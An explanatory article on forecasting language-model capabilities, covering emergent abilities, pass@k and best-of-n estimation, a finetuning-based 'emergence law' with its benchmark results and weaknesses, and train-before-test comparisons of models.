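# Finetuning and Best-of-n Sampling as Predictors of Frontier Model Capabilities

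## The prediction problem and the two cheap tests

Developers build a large language model by training a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over an enormous quantity of text. This stage, called pretraining, is expensive, and developers must choose the model's size, data and architecture before they know what the finished model can do. Two cheap measurements on existing models may help them predict this. The first is finetuning, in which developers train an existing model a little further on a comparatively small set of examples of the task in question and then score it. The second is repeated sampling, in which the model attempts each problem many times and developers either count the successes or submit the attempt that looks best. Submitting the best-looking of n attempts is called best-of-n sampling. A measurement used to make such a prediction is called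 a surrogate, and the expensive or not yet obtainable result it should predict is called its target.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, list three groups that want such forecasts: developers choosing architectures and data, policymakers who need time to prepare for dangerous capabilities, and businesses deciding where to invest. The need is greater under an "if-then commitment", in which a developer promises to take a specific step, such as pausing training or tightening security, once a model crosses some capability threshold. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, argued in a 2025 call for research proposals that evaluations are not mature enough to support such commitments, because they measure present performance more than they predict future capabilities.

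### Why loss is predictable and task scores often are not

Pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a body of text. Lower is better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Reducing the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 nats raises the geometric average probability of the true next token from about 0.11 to about 0.14.

Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows. Before GPT-4 was complete, OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to the losses of much smaller models, where C is training compute and c is the loss that remains no matter how much compute is used. Some of the smaller models used 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy.

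Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict. Pretrained models are usually tested by few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a handful of worked examples followed by a new question, and the model is not trained on the task. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases in which few-shot scores stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climb. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, until the version with 13 billion parameters, whose training took about 2·10^22 arithmetic operations. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 operations before their scores rose. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

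A flat score can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. On the Word in Context benchmark, GPT-3 failed to beat chance even at its full 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed.

Capabilities are hard to predict partly because parameters and compute are crude measures of how much a model has learned. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, pretrained more than 30 models on one corpus and plotted their scores against loss instead. Models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters then fell on the same curve. But on MMLU, a four-option exam in 57 subjects, accuracy still stayed around 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then began to rise. The pretraining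 loss at which a score first rises above chance is the task's emergence point. The value 2.2 applies only to their corpus, because losses on different corpora are not comparable. An evaluator who has only models at 2.5 and 2.3 nats gets around 25% from both, and those scores don't show where accuracy will start to rise.

A smooth loss can produce a score that stays flat and then rises sharply, for at least two reasons. The loss averages over the whole corpus, and only a small part of that text bears on any one exam. Probabilities also compound. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.7. The probability of the whole answer is then 0.7^20, or about 0.08%. At 0.8 per token it is 1.2%, and at 0.9 it is 12%. The loss per token falls steadily, from 0.36 to 0.22 to 0.11 nats, but the score on a test that accepts only complete answers stays near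 zero until the last step.

Multiple-choice tests add a further complication because the score also depends on the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined each step of the score calculation for five model families on twelve benchmarks. On the ARC Challenge science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probabilities to count only the listed options reduced that share to about 40%, and scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the link again. Forecasting accuracy therefore also requires forecasting how probability moves among the wrong answers.

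Researchers dispute how far these jumps are artefacts of the metric, but the jumps are hard to predict either way. Wei and colleagues found that loss on the correct answers of six emergent tasks improved while the scores were still flat, but this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise sharply. According to Snell and colleagues, extrapolation can be very accurate once some models are past the emergence point, but no method had been known for cases where every available model is still at chance.

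### Finetuning

Finetuning changes the model's weights, whereas few-shot prompting does not, and the two can give very different results. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) tested a 12-billion-parameter GPT model on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with unit tests. The model solved none of the problems with one attempt at each. After finetuning on public code, the resulting model, Codex, solved 28.8%, and further finetuning on correct standalone functions raised this to 37.7%.

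The code training used 100 billion tokens, so it was not a small test. Finetuning as a surrogate takes much less training, and some of the most informative runs by Snell and colleagues used a few hundred examples each.

### Pass rates, pass@k and best-of-n

Language models usually generate text by sampling each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The pass rate p of a problem is the probability that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the samples are independent, pass@k for a single problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

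Nobody knows p exactly, so pass@k has to come from data. Drawing k samples and checking whether any of them passes is valid but very noisy. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n (they used 200) for each problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized subsets of the n samples that contain no correct answer. Any k of the samples are themselves k independent draws from the model, so over many repetitions this share averages exactly (1 − p)^k, and the estimator is unbiased. One batch of 200 samples then yields pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100 together.

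Substituting the observed pass rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p and chance variation in c/n raises its average. The error is slight with many samples but serious with few. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with 50 passes in 200 samples, where this shortcut estimates pass@10 at 0.944 and the combinatorial estimator gives 0.948. With only ten samples and a true pass rate of 0.1, the shortcut averages 0.49, while the true pass@10 is 0.65.

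A task's pass@k depends on coverage, which is how much probability the model already gives to correct answers across the task's problems. The average pass rate does not determine pass@k, because problems differ so much. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which Codex had pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 tries, the easier two are practically certain to be solved, and the hardest has about a 39% chance. Pass@k also depends on the sampling settings. Raising the temperature makes the draws more varied, which lowers accuracy on a single try but helps when there are many. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100.

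Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k sampled answers is correct. Picking out a correct answer requires a verifier, which can be unit tests, a proof checker, a person, or a reward model (a second network that scores answers). Pass@k is the accuracy a perfect verifier would achieve. Best-of-n submits the one answer that the available verifier ranks highest, which may be wrong even when another sampled answer is correct. Best-of-n accuracy can therefore equal pass@n but never exceed it.

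Most of the gain from best-of-n sampling can depend on the verifier used to pick the answer. Chen and colleagues found that a further finetuned Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one try, and 77.5% with 100 tries when they used the benchmark's own unit tests to pick the answer. Picking the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, which needs no tests, raised the score to 44.5%, about a sixth of that improvement. Picking by total log-probability could be slightly worse than picking at random.

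### A worked example

Suppose a model has a pass rate of 0.001 on each of 100 problems. If an evaluator allows one try per problem, the model will score zero with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%. A better model with a pass rate of 0.01 on every problem, a tenfold improvement, still scores zero about 37% of the time, and its expected score is one problem out of 100. In roughly four out of ten comparisons between the two, the better model will not score higher. When it does, the margin is usually one or two problems, which could easily be attributed to luck.

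With 1,000 tries per problem, each model produces 100,000 answers. The weaker one gets about 100 of them right, give or take 10, and the stronger about 1,000, give or take 32. The improvement is now unmistakable. (Counting correct answers works better here than counting solved problems: the weaker model solves about 63 problems at least once and the stronger nearly all 100, so that measure is already close to its ceiling.)

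*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines a test's resolution as the smallest difference in probability it can detect. The paper reports that small models had pass rates on the order of 10^−5, which improved steadily with model size. An ordinary test would have scored these models at zero.

### Three targets

The results that people try to predict with these tests are of three kinds, and discussions often run them together.

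- A larger model. The target is the score of a model with more pretraining behind it, typically one that nobody has built yet. Snell and colleagues pose the question as whether "GPT-N+1" will do better than chance on a task where today's models do not.
- The same model after more training. This could be finetuning, or reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer samples answers and raises the probability of those that earn a reward.
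- The same model with more attempts. The weights stay as they are, and the target is, say, pass@10,000 or best-of-10,000, which the evaluator would like to know without paying for 10,000 samples per problem.

People confuse the three because one measurement can serve for all of them. A pass@100 of 70% measures what the present model can do with 100 attempts and a perfect verifier. Treating it as the score of next year's model, or of this model after RL, needs a further argument. The result also depends on elicitation, the effort that goes into getting a model to show its best performance. Open Philanthropy asked evaluators to report this effort along with pass@k and best-of-k, since a careless baseline makes any later gain look bigger than it was.

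There are three proposed reasons why a low-compute test today should predict such targets. First, models may be making real progress that is too small for the usual test to detect but shows up when they are sampled many times. Second, pretraining may have given a model most of an ability that a few examples in a prompt cannot bring out but a little training can, so that a finetuned weak model resembles a stronger one with a prompt. This is the idea behind "emergence laws". Third, inference compute, the computation used to produce answers, may partly substitute for training compute, so that a small model with many tries performs like a large model with one.

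The trade in that last case can be measured by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from a given technique. For example, in Chen and colleagues' results, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, solved 27.7% of HumanEval with 100 tries per problem, close to the 28.8% that the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved with one. This comparison is suggestive at best, because Codex had also had far more training on code and the two models may have solved different problems.

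### What a valid surrogate needs

A surrogate metric has to vary between models even where their scores on the target task are still flat. Few-shot accuracy cannot do this, by construction. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* that small models and early checkpoints can all have indistinguishable accuracies on hard reasoning tasks, which leaves no trend to fit. The variation also has to be related to the task. Loss on generic web text varies between models, but across 18 reasoning models and six hard benchmarks its rank correlation with the actual scores was only 0.36.

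Repeated sampling meets this requirement for programs or free-form answers, where a guess is almost never right. It does badly on multiple choice, because a model that picks at random among four options has a pass@10 of 94%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the noise from guessing can hide what small models have learned. Finetuning can also be used on multiple choice, and Snell and colleagues tried it on MMLU, among other tasks.

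The relation between surrogate and target must also hold outside the range where it was fitted, which is harder to check because the necessary data do not exist yet. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss, and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, were too noisy, or showed no trend. Results also depended on the experimental set-up. CommonsenseQA scaled cleanly in one group's experiments but not in another's, and BoolQ appeared to have no trend in one study because that study's models spanned too narrow a range of losses.

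*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss tracks capability across changes of scale, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stay fixed. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci warn in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) that this relation can break down completely when the data change. A relation fitted on one developer's models is therefore weak evidence about another developer's.

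In addition to predicting GPT-4's loss, OpenAI predicted its pass rates on HumanEval from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, and registered the predictions before training finished. It sorted the problems into six bands of difficulty, and the predictions were good for nearly all of them. The main miss was on the easiest band, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. But the method only works on problems that even the small models solve at least once within a large sampling budget, because very low pass rates are hard or impossible to estimate. OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of the bands, and a small model's score on those problems is least useful for predicting how a large one will do.

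## Finetuning small models to predict when larger ones will succeed

Finetuning may give a signal even when repeated sampling finds no correct answers. Snell and colleagues took models that scored at chance on a benchmark with a few-shot prompt and finetuned them on varying amounts of its data. From the results, they estimated how low the pretraining loss must fall before a model succeeds from the prompt alone. Their method uses weak models with some task training as surrogates for a stronger model with none.

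Snell and colleagues worked mostly with OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA models, and used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through pretraining. When plotted against pretraining loss, scores after finetuning were flat at first and then rose, as few-shot scores did, but the rise began in weaker models. With more finetuning data, it began in even weaker models. Models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters behaved alike at equal pretraining loss, both before and after finetuning. The researchers could therefore use several checkpoints from one training run instead of pretraining models of different sizes.

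The simpler solution of switching from accuracy to a smoother metric, log-probabilities, did not remove the flat stretch on MMLU or on CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge).

### The emergence law

They described each score curve with a ReLU, a function that is flat up to a corner and then follows a straight line:

$$\text{Perf}(L) = A \cdot \max(E - L,\ 0) + B$$

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, E is the emergence point, and A is how much the score rises for each nat that the loss falls below E. Earlier work had found that an exponential curve describes scores well, but the paper uses a ReLU because it has a definite corner, which is the point to be predicted. The sloped part is not meant to forecast how good later models will be.

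Finetuning on D examples moves the corner. Snell and colleagues found that a power law in the logarithm of D described the movement well, and they call it an emergence law:

$$E(D) = k \cdot \log(D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Suppose, for illustration, that k = 0.0001, α = 4 and C = 1.80, with natural logarithms. The emergence point is then 2.33 nats after finetuning on 5,000 examples, 1.95 after finetuning on 500, and 1.80 with a five-example prompt. A model with a pretraining loss of 2.1 would beat chance after finetuning on 5,000 examples but not 500, while a model with a loss of 1.9 would need only 500. Neither could do the task from the prompt, but finetuning them would show where the emergence point lies at two values of D.

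Nobody observes E(D) directly, only scores. Snell and colleagues therefore put the emergence law into the ReLU and fitted all five parameters at once, by minimising the squared error over every finetuning run:

$$\text{Perf}(L, D) = A \cdot \max\left(k \cdot \log(D)^{\alpha} + C - L,\ 0\right) + B$$

This assumes that more finetuning data shifts the corner but leaves the slope A unchanged. They weighted each run in inverse proportion to D, because the runs with the least data are closest to the prompt they want to predict. They also allowed a slightly higher floor for finetuned models, which pick up trivial patterns such as the most common answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, always giving the most common training answer scores 2.6%. With that adjustment, they could also include the chance-level few-shot scores in the fit, as evidence that emergence had not happened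 yet. This made little difference to the accuracy of the predictions.

The last step is to set D to the number of examples in the prompt, which was five for MMLU, and calculate E. This treats five examples in a prompt as equivalent to finetuning on five examples, although prompting doesn't change the weights. Snell and colleagues tried values of D from a single example to ten times the number in the prompt, and the predictions hardly changed. This is only limited reassurance, because a curve like the one in the illustration is almost flat at that end, and going from 1 example to 50 changes E by only 0.02 nats. For such a curve, the prediction is almost equal to the constant C, which is determined by runs that used hundreds of examples or more.

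### Results on four benchmarks

Snell and colleagues fitted the law using only the 3-billion-parameter model, with six to nine checkpoints per task. The earliest had seen 10 billion tokens and the last about a trillion. They finetuned each checkpoint on the full training data and on two random subsets at each of several smaller sizes. That comes to 78 finetuning runs for MMLU and 189 for CoLA, a test of whether a sentence is grammatical, before any search for good training settings. (MMLU has no proper training set, so they trained on its test questions and scored on its validation questions.)

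Snell and colleagues used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to check the predictions. They fitted a ReLU to the few-shot scores of all three model sizes, took the point where it bends as the true emergence point, and counted a prediction as successful if it fell within 0.1 nats of that point.

| Task | Predicted point (nats) | True point | Error | 90% interval | Compute ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
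| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 1.825–1.869 | 4.3x |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 1.813–2.003 | 3.9x |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.9x |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 1.712–1.804 | 2.3x |

For the last column, Snell and colleagues removed the latest checkpoints, refitted the law, and found the weakest set of models that still gave a successful prediction. The column compares the compute of the best model in that set with that of the earliest checkpoint past the emergence point. Berti and colleagues call this fourfold range a limitation of the method, and Snell and colleagues contrast it with the 1,000-fold range of OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast for problems that small models sometimes solved.

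All four best estimates count as successes, but the true point lies outside the 90% interval on two of the four tasks, MMLU and CoLA. If the intervals were right and the tasks independent, two or more misses would happen only about 5% of the time. The intervals come from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many sets of parameter values, favouring those that fit the data well. The MCMC sampler was unstable until Snell and colleagues tuned a temperature setting that affects how widely the draws spread, so the width of the intervals depends partly on the setting they chose. They also computed intervals by bootstrapping, which means refitting the law to randomly resampled data, and these missed on the same two tasks.

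The 0.1-nat criterion allows an error equivalent to about a 2.6-fold difference in model size. This estimate comes from the paper's losses for Meta's Llama 2 models, which fall by 0.075 nats between the 34-billion-parameter model (1.575) and the 70-billion one (1.5). The actual errors were smaller, equivalent to a factor of about 1.5 in size on MMLU and 1.9 on CoLA. These conversions are rough, since OpenLLaMA was trained on different data from Llama 2.

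The criterion is also loose enough that, on some tasks, an evaluator could pass by always guessing that emergence will come at the loss of the best model available. At the Llama 2 rate, a model with 1.9 times the compute is only about 0.07 nats better, and one with 2.3 times the compute about 0.09. This guess would probably pass on CommonsenseQA and CoLA at the ranges where the law passed, so the law's successes there are weak evidence for it. At around four times the compute, the gap is about 0.15 nats and the guess would fail, so MMLU and GSM8K provide better evidence.

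For GSM8K, however, three of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints in the fit were technically already past the emergence point. Using them was not unreasonable, because they scored below 3% and an evaluator without the larger models would have taken them for failures. When Snell and colleagues dropped the last three checkpoints, the prediction missed narrowly, with an error of 0.110 nats. When they dropped the last four, the error was 0.044 nats, and the 3.9x figure comes from that fit. MMLU is therefore the only case without this complication in which the prediction was about four times ahead.

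### How easily the fit breaks

Snell and colleagues also refitted the law with parts of the data left out. Of the 72 results they list, 26 missed the true emergence point by more than 0.1 nats, and some missed by more than 1 nat, although all four true points lie between 1.8 and 2.0.

On CommonsenseQA, removing only the final checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. Snell and colleagues also had two random subsets of finetuning examples at each size, so they could fit the law to each set of subsets alone. The predictions from one set succeeded on all four tasks, but those from the other failed on three, with an error of 1.557 nats on CommonsenseQA. The smallest finetuning sets mattered most for CommonsenseQA and CoLA, as expected when extrapolating to a handful of examples. But the MMLU prediction failed when they removed the two largest sizes and improved when they removed the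 three smallest. Because the error varies this much with the data used, the 0.003 nats must be partly luck.

An evaluator using the method in practice would not know the true emergence point, and the intervals would not reliably reveal a bad fit. In the CommonsenseQA fit without the final checkpoint, 95% of the MCMC draws were off by at least 0.86 nats. A better check is to repeat the leave-out exercise, which requires no larger model, and to distrust any prediction that changes substantially between fits.

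The formula has had little independent testing. Replacing its power law in log D with one in D gave worse predictions, but that comparison used the same four tasks as the main results.

None of these refits can show how much depends on the pretraining run, because all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints come from one run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined this in Pythia, a family of small open models with ten versions at each size that differ only in their random seed. The ability to continue a repeated pattern appeared at different points in training depending on the seed. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, and some of the smallest never did. That task is far simpler than MMLU, where many separate pieces of knowledge contribute to the score and may average out some of the randomness. Still, if emergence points vary by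 seed, part of the error in predicting a future model is irreducible, and a fit to one run will underestimate that error.

### Comparing two pretraining datasets

A developer who could predict emergence might choose between pretraining datasets without training a large model on each. Snell and colleagues tried this with OpenLLaMA V1 and V2, which were trained on different corpora. To make the losses comparable, they measured both on held-out text from C4, a public web dataset. Using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, they predicted that V2 would begin to succeed on MMLU at a loss of 2.311 nats and V1 at 2.254. The actual losses were 2.318 and 2.226. V2 did begin to succeed earlier, at a higher loss, which suggests that its data were better for MMLU.

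The predicted order was correct, but with only one pair of datasets, a random guess would be correct half the time. The errors are small, but both predictions would have passed the 0.1-nat test even if they had been swapped. V2 also used a different tokenizer, which makes per-token losses less comparable between the two. Choosing between datasets depends on the difference between their emergence points, which was 0.092 nats here. A method with a tolerance of 0.1 nats cannot reliably detect a difference that small.

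### The APPS forecast

Larger open models could already do the tasks in all four benchmarks, so Snell and colleagues also tested Llama 2 on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. With few-shot prompts and a single attempt per problem, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models solved 0.04% of the problems and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. Finetuning shifted the point of emergence here as well. Extrapolating to a prompt with two examples, they predicted emergence at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model.

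To convert this into a model size, they fitted a curve relating loss to parameter count in the Llama 2 series, which gave an estimate of about 325 billion parameters. The 90% interval is 244 to 509 billion with MCMC and 225 to 830 billion with bootstrapping.

Nobody has verified this prediction, and doing so would require a much larger model trained on Llama 2's data. Snell and colleagues point out that those data were reportedly not optimised for code. A later model that solves APPS problems after training on far more code would neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

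Even the wider interval may be too narrow. The ReLU was fit to only three models, the minimum it requires. In the leave-out tests on the other benchmarks, fits to three checkpoints missed by more than 0.1 nats in 4 of 12 cases. The curve that converts loss to model size has three parameters and was fit to four losses that Snell and colleagues took from a published plot. The intervals account for uncertainty in the emergence point but not in this curve. Their figures imply that an error of 0.1 nats in either direction would put emergence anywhere from roughly 110 billion to more than a trillion parameters. The experiment does establish that the shift from finetuning also occurs on a hard coding task and in larger models.

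### Does finetuning surface an ability or teach it?

Snell and colleagues leave open why finetuning moves the emergence point. Finetuning may let the weak model use an ability it mostly already has, or it may build the ability earlier than pretraining would have.

The extrapolation makes most sense if finetuning brings out an ability the model already has. The number of examples needed then measures how far the model is from using the ability unaided, and further pretraining should shrink that number until a prompt is enough. If finetuning supplies the ability instead, the score measures how quickly a model learns the task from examples. Better models may learn faster, so the corner would still move with D and the formula would still return a value for E. But the pretraining text might not contain what the finetuning examples contained. For example, if a benchmark tested the arbitrary codes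 in a company's private catalogue, a model could learn them by finetuning, but no amount of pretraining on public text would let it produce them from a prompt with five examples.

The paper's own evidence comes from other ways of adapting a model to MMLU. LoRA is a form of finetuning that restricts the change in each adapted weight matrix to a simple pattern, and the rank is a measure of that pattern's complexity. Even at rank 1, the simplest possible, LoRA moved the emergence point about as far as full finetuning did. Prefix tuning learns a short sequence of vectors to put in front of the input, in effect an optimised prompt, without changing the weights. It improved models already past the emergence point but did not move the point. Going from no examples in the prompt to five did not move it either.

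Finetuning seems to mostly use what the model already has, since such a small change to the weights is enough. The MMLU results also suggest this, because a few hundred exam questions cannot contain the knowledge needed for 57 subjects. The prefix-tuning result is evidence against it, because an ability that only needed the right prompt should have improved with an optimised one. However, the prefix was only eight positions long, larger versions trained unstably, and Snell and colleagues allow that prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples might have more effect. Most likely, the weak models have the relevant knowledge but cannot use it in this format until their weights are changed. This is less clear for GSM8K, where the finetuning data contained worked solutions and could have taught a method as well as a format.

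Research on other tasks gives some support to the surfacing account. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, cites evidence that finetuning improves abilities mainly by strengthening existing circuits. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) studies a task closer to pure teaching, in which models learn to match medical terms to their identifiers in a standard catalogue. Even there, the strongest predictor of fast learning was whether the pretrained model already had some trace of the right answer but did not reliably produce it. The paper suggests, somewhat speculatively, that finetuning shifts probability towards associations that already exist in weak form.

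The type of training does not settle whether a model already had an ability or was taught it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that finetuning on good enough demonstrations can transmit behaviour the model would never have produced, while RL may only amplify what it could already do. The measurements behind an emergence law do not settle it either. According to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), accuracy, loss curves and the number of examples needed do not cleanly separate surfacing an ability from teaching it. The same paper notes that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with little data, which is a safety concern. For that concern, the current model's finetuned score matters regardless of what it predicts about the next model.

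### When the training recipe changes

The models in the main experiments are all transformers of the same design, trained in the same way, that differ only in size and amount of training. The next frontier model will usually differ from the last in data, training method and often architecture. Snell and colleagues say their laws may not transfer to models with a substantially different architecture, or to models trained by distillation, in which a model learns from another's outputs.

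An emergence law depends on the training recipe in two ways. It assumes that pretraining loss determines the few-shot score, which holds reasonably well if the data stay fixed. It also assumes that pretraining loss determines how a model responds to finetuning, which can fail even when the first assumption holds. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes "catastrophic overtraining", in which very long pretraining makes a model adapt worse to finetuning, especially when the finetuning task is unlike the pretraining data. According to the paper, the problem should grow as developers train small models for longer to reduce the cost of running them. Such a model could have a low pretraining loss and still respond poorly to finetuning. An evaluator who saw a smaller shift than usual might then conclude that the ability is further away than it is.

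This could affect an emergence law even within one training run, since the checkpoints with the lowest loss are also the most trained. Nothing in the OpenLLaMA results shows that it happened there, but a developer with heavily trained small models should check for it.

The data mixture can also affect when an ability appears, as the OpenLLaMA comparison illustrates. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) studies this timing directly, rather than predicting it through finetuning, and finds that repetition in the training data can help an ability emerge.

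Poorly chosen training settings can have a similar effect on developers who train their own series of small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that very small models are much more sensitive than larger ones to settings such as the learning rate. No scaling law was visible with 4 configurations tried at each size, and it took 256 to get an accurate one. Those models had 4 to 34 million parameters, and the sensitivity fades with size, so a 3-billion-parameter model should be less affected. Refitting the emergence law for each new recipe is safest, but it requires pretraining a small model on that recipe first, which uses up some of the compute the method saves.

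### Replications and extensions

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the emergence law, on the original tasks or new ones, or a fit to models trained heavily with RL. The closest extension replaces finetuning with hints. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave weak models varying amounts of help with each problem, such as the first part of a written solution or the whole solution with some words hidden. They fitted a single S-shaped surface to accuracy as a function of model scale and amount of help, then used it to predict a large model's accuracy with no help. They describe varying the amount of finetuning data as another instance of the same general approach.

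Their forecasts covered much more than a fourfold range. On Delphi, a series of models built for studying scale, they used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to predict the GSM8K accuracy of one trained with 10^23. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%, while a standard curve fitted to the same models without hints was 13 points too low. But the method also needed a stronger model that was given the solution, and it mixed that model's next-token predictions into each step of an answer. The two simpler kinds of hint, which need only written solutions, erred substantially in opposite directions beyond about ten times the compute, so averaging them cancelled part of the error.

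van Adrichem and colleagues also measured how much the random seed matters. With several seeds at nearly every compute level, the average forecasting error on Delphi was 3.3 points. With the original runs, mostly one per level, it was 10.2. Emergence laws fitted to a single OpenLLaMA run may have a similar weakness, although nobody has tested it.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also applied the simpler hints to families of finished models, including Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, which were trained further after pretraining. For Qwen2.5 on a set of competition maths problems, a curve fitted to the two smallest models' scores without hints predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100%, but it scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points. These results are encouraging for models trained beyond pretraining, but the comparison is between sizes within a family,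 and the researchers caution that only Delphi was trained as a series on one data recipe.

In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) compared ten base models, which had only been pretrained, with the coding agents that developers made from them. The base models' scores on HumanEval, the short Python problems, had a rank correlation of −0.394 with the finished agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The correlation was 0.964 for a measure of how much probability each base model gave to the decisive edit in another agent's successful attempt. Yu and colleagues did not finetune anything, and they ranked existing models rather than predicting when an ability would appear. But their results show that tests of a base model can indicate how well it will later perform as an agent, and that the choice of test matters a great deal.

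Extending the emergence law to such models would require changing its variables, because pretraining loss stops measuring a model's progress once pretraining ends, while RL can keep raising its scores. Two models with the same pretraining loss may therefore perform very differently. The law would have to include the amount and kind of RL, unless these were the same for the small and large models. Nobody seems to have published the finetuning runs needed to fit such a law. Snell and colleagues also suspect that finetuning on a narrow task will work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

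## Finetuning every model on the same data before comparing them

An emergence law compares checkpoints trained on the same text, but evaluators often have to compare models from different developers, whose pretraining data differ and are often secret. A model trained on thousands of exam-style questions will do better on an exam than an equally capable model trained on none. Moritz Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems corrects for this by finetuning every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it.

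### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses "training on the test task" to mean any practice that brings knowledge of the evaluation tasks into training. The term doesn't cover leaking the test's own questions, which everyone agrees is wrong. For example, the developers of Qwen 1.5 included instruction data in pretraining, and Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 by checking how different mixtures affected benchmark scores. The paper treats these practices as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compares them to athletes training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and athletes everywhere took it up.

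To correct for differences in earlier practice, the evaluator finetunes every model on the same set of training examples for the task before testing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) call this train-before-test in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. It relies on practice having diminishing returns. A model that has already had plenty of practice gains much less from the shared data than a model that has had none, so with enough of this data the head start disappears.

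In this invented example, two models take two multiple-choice tests with four options per question. Model B has learned more of the answers than model A, but the two were trained on different formats. When a model hasn't learned an answer, or can't give it in the required format, it picks an option at random and is right a quarter of the time. Finetuning trains both models to use the required format 95% of the time but doesn't teach them any new answers.

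| Test | Model | Knows the answer | Can use the format | Score before finetuning | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 50% | 90% | 59% | 61% |
| 1 | B | 60% | 40% | 43% | 68% |
| 2 | A | 50% | 50% | 44% | 61% |
| 2 | B | 60% | 80% | 61% | 68% |

Before finetuning, model A scores 16 points higher than model B on the first test, and model B scores 17 points higher on the second. After both models are finetuned on the same data, model B scores higher on both tests.

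### Older and newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They split the models at November 2023, around when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices, and fitted

$$A = \alpha \cdot \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is the score from random guessing, and c_e is the point where scores start to rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

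They then finetuned all 56 models for three passes over the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths examples. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the finetuning, and some rose from chance accuracy to well above it.

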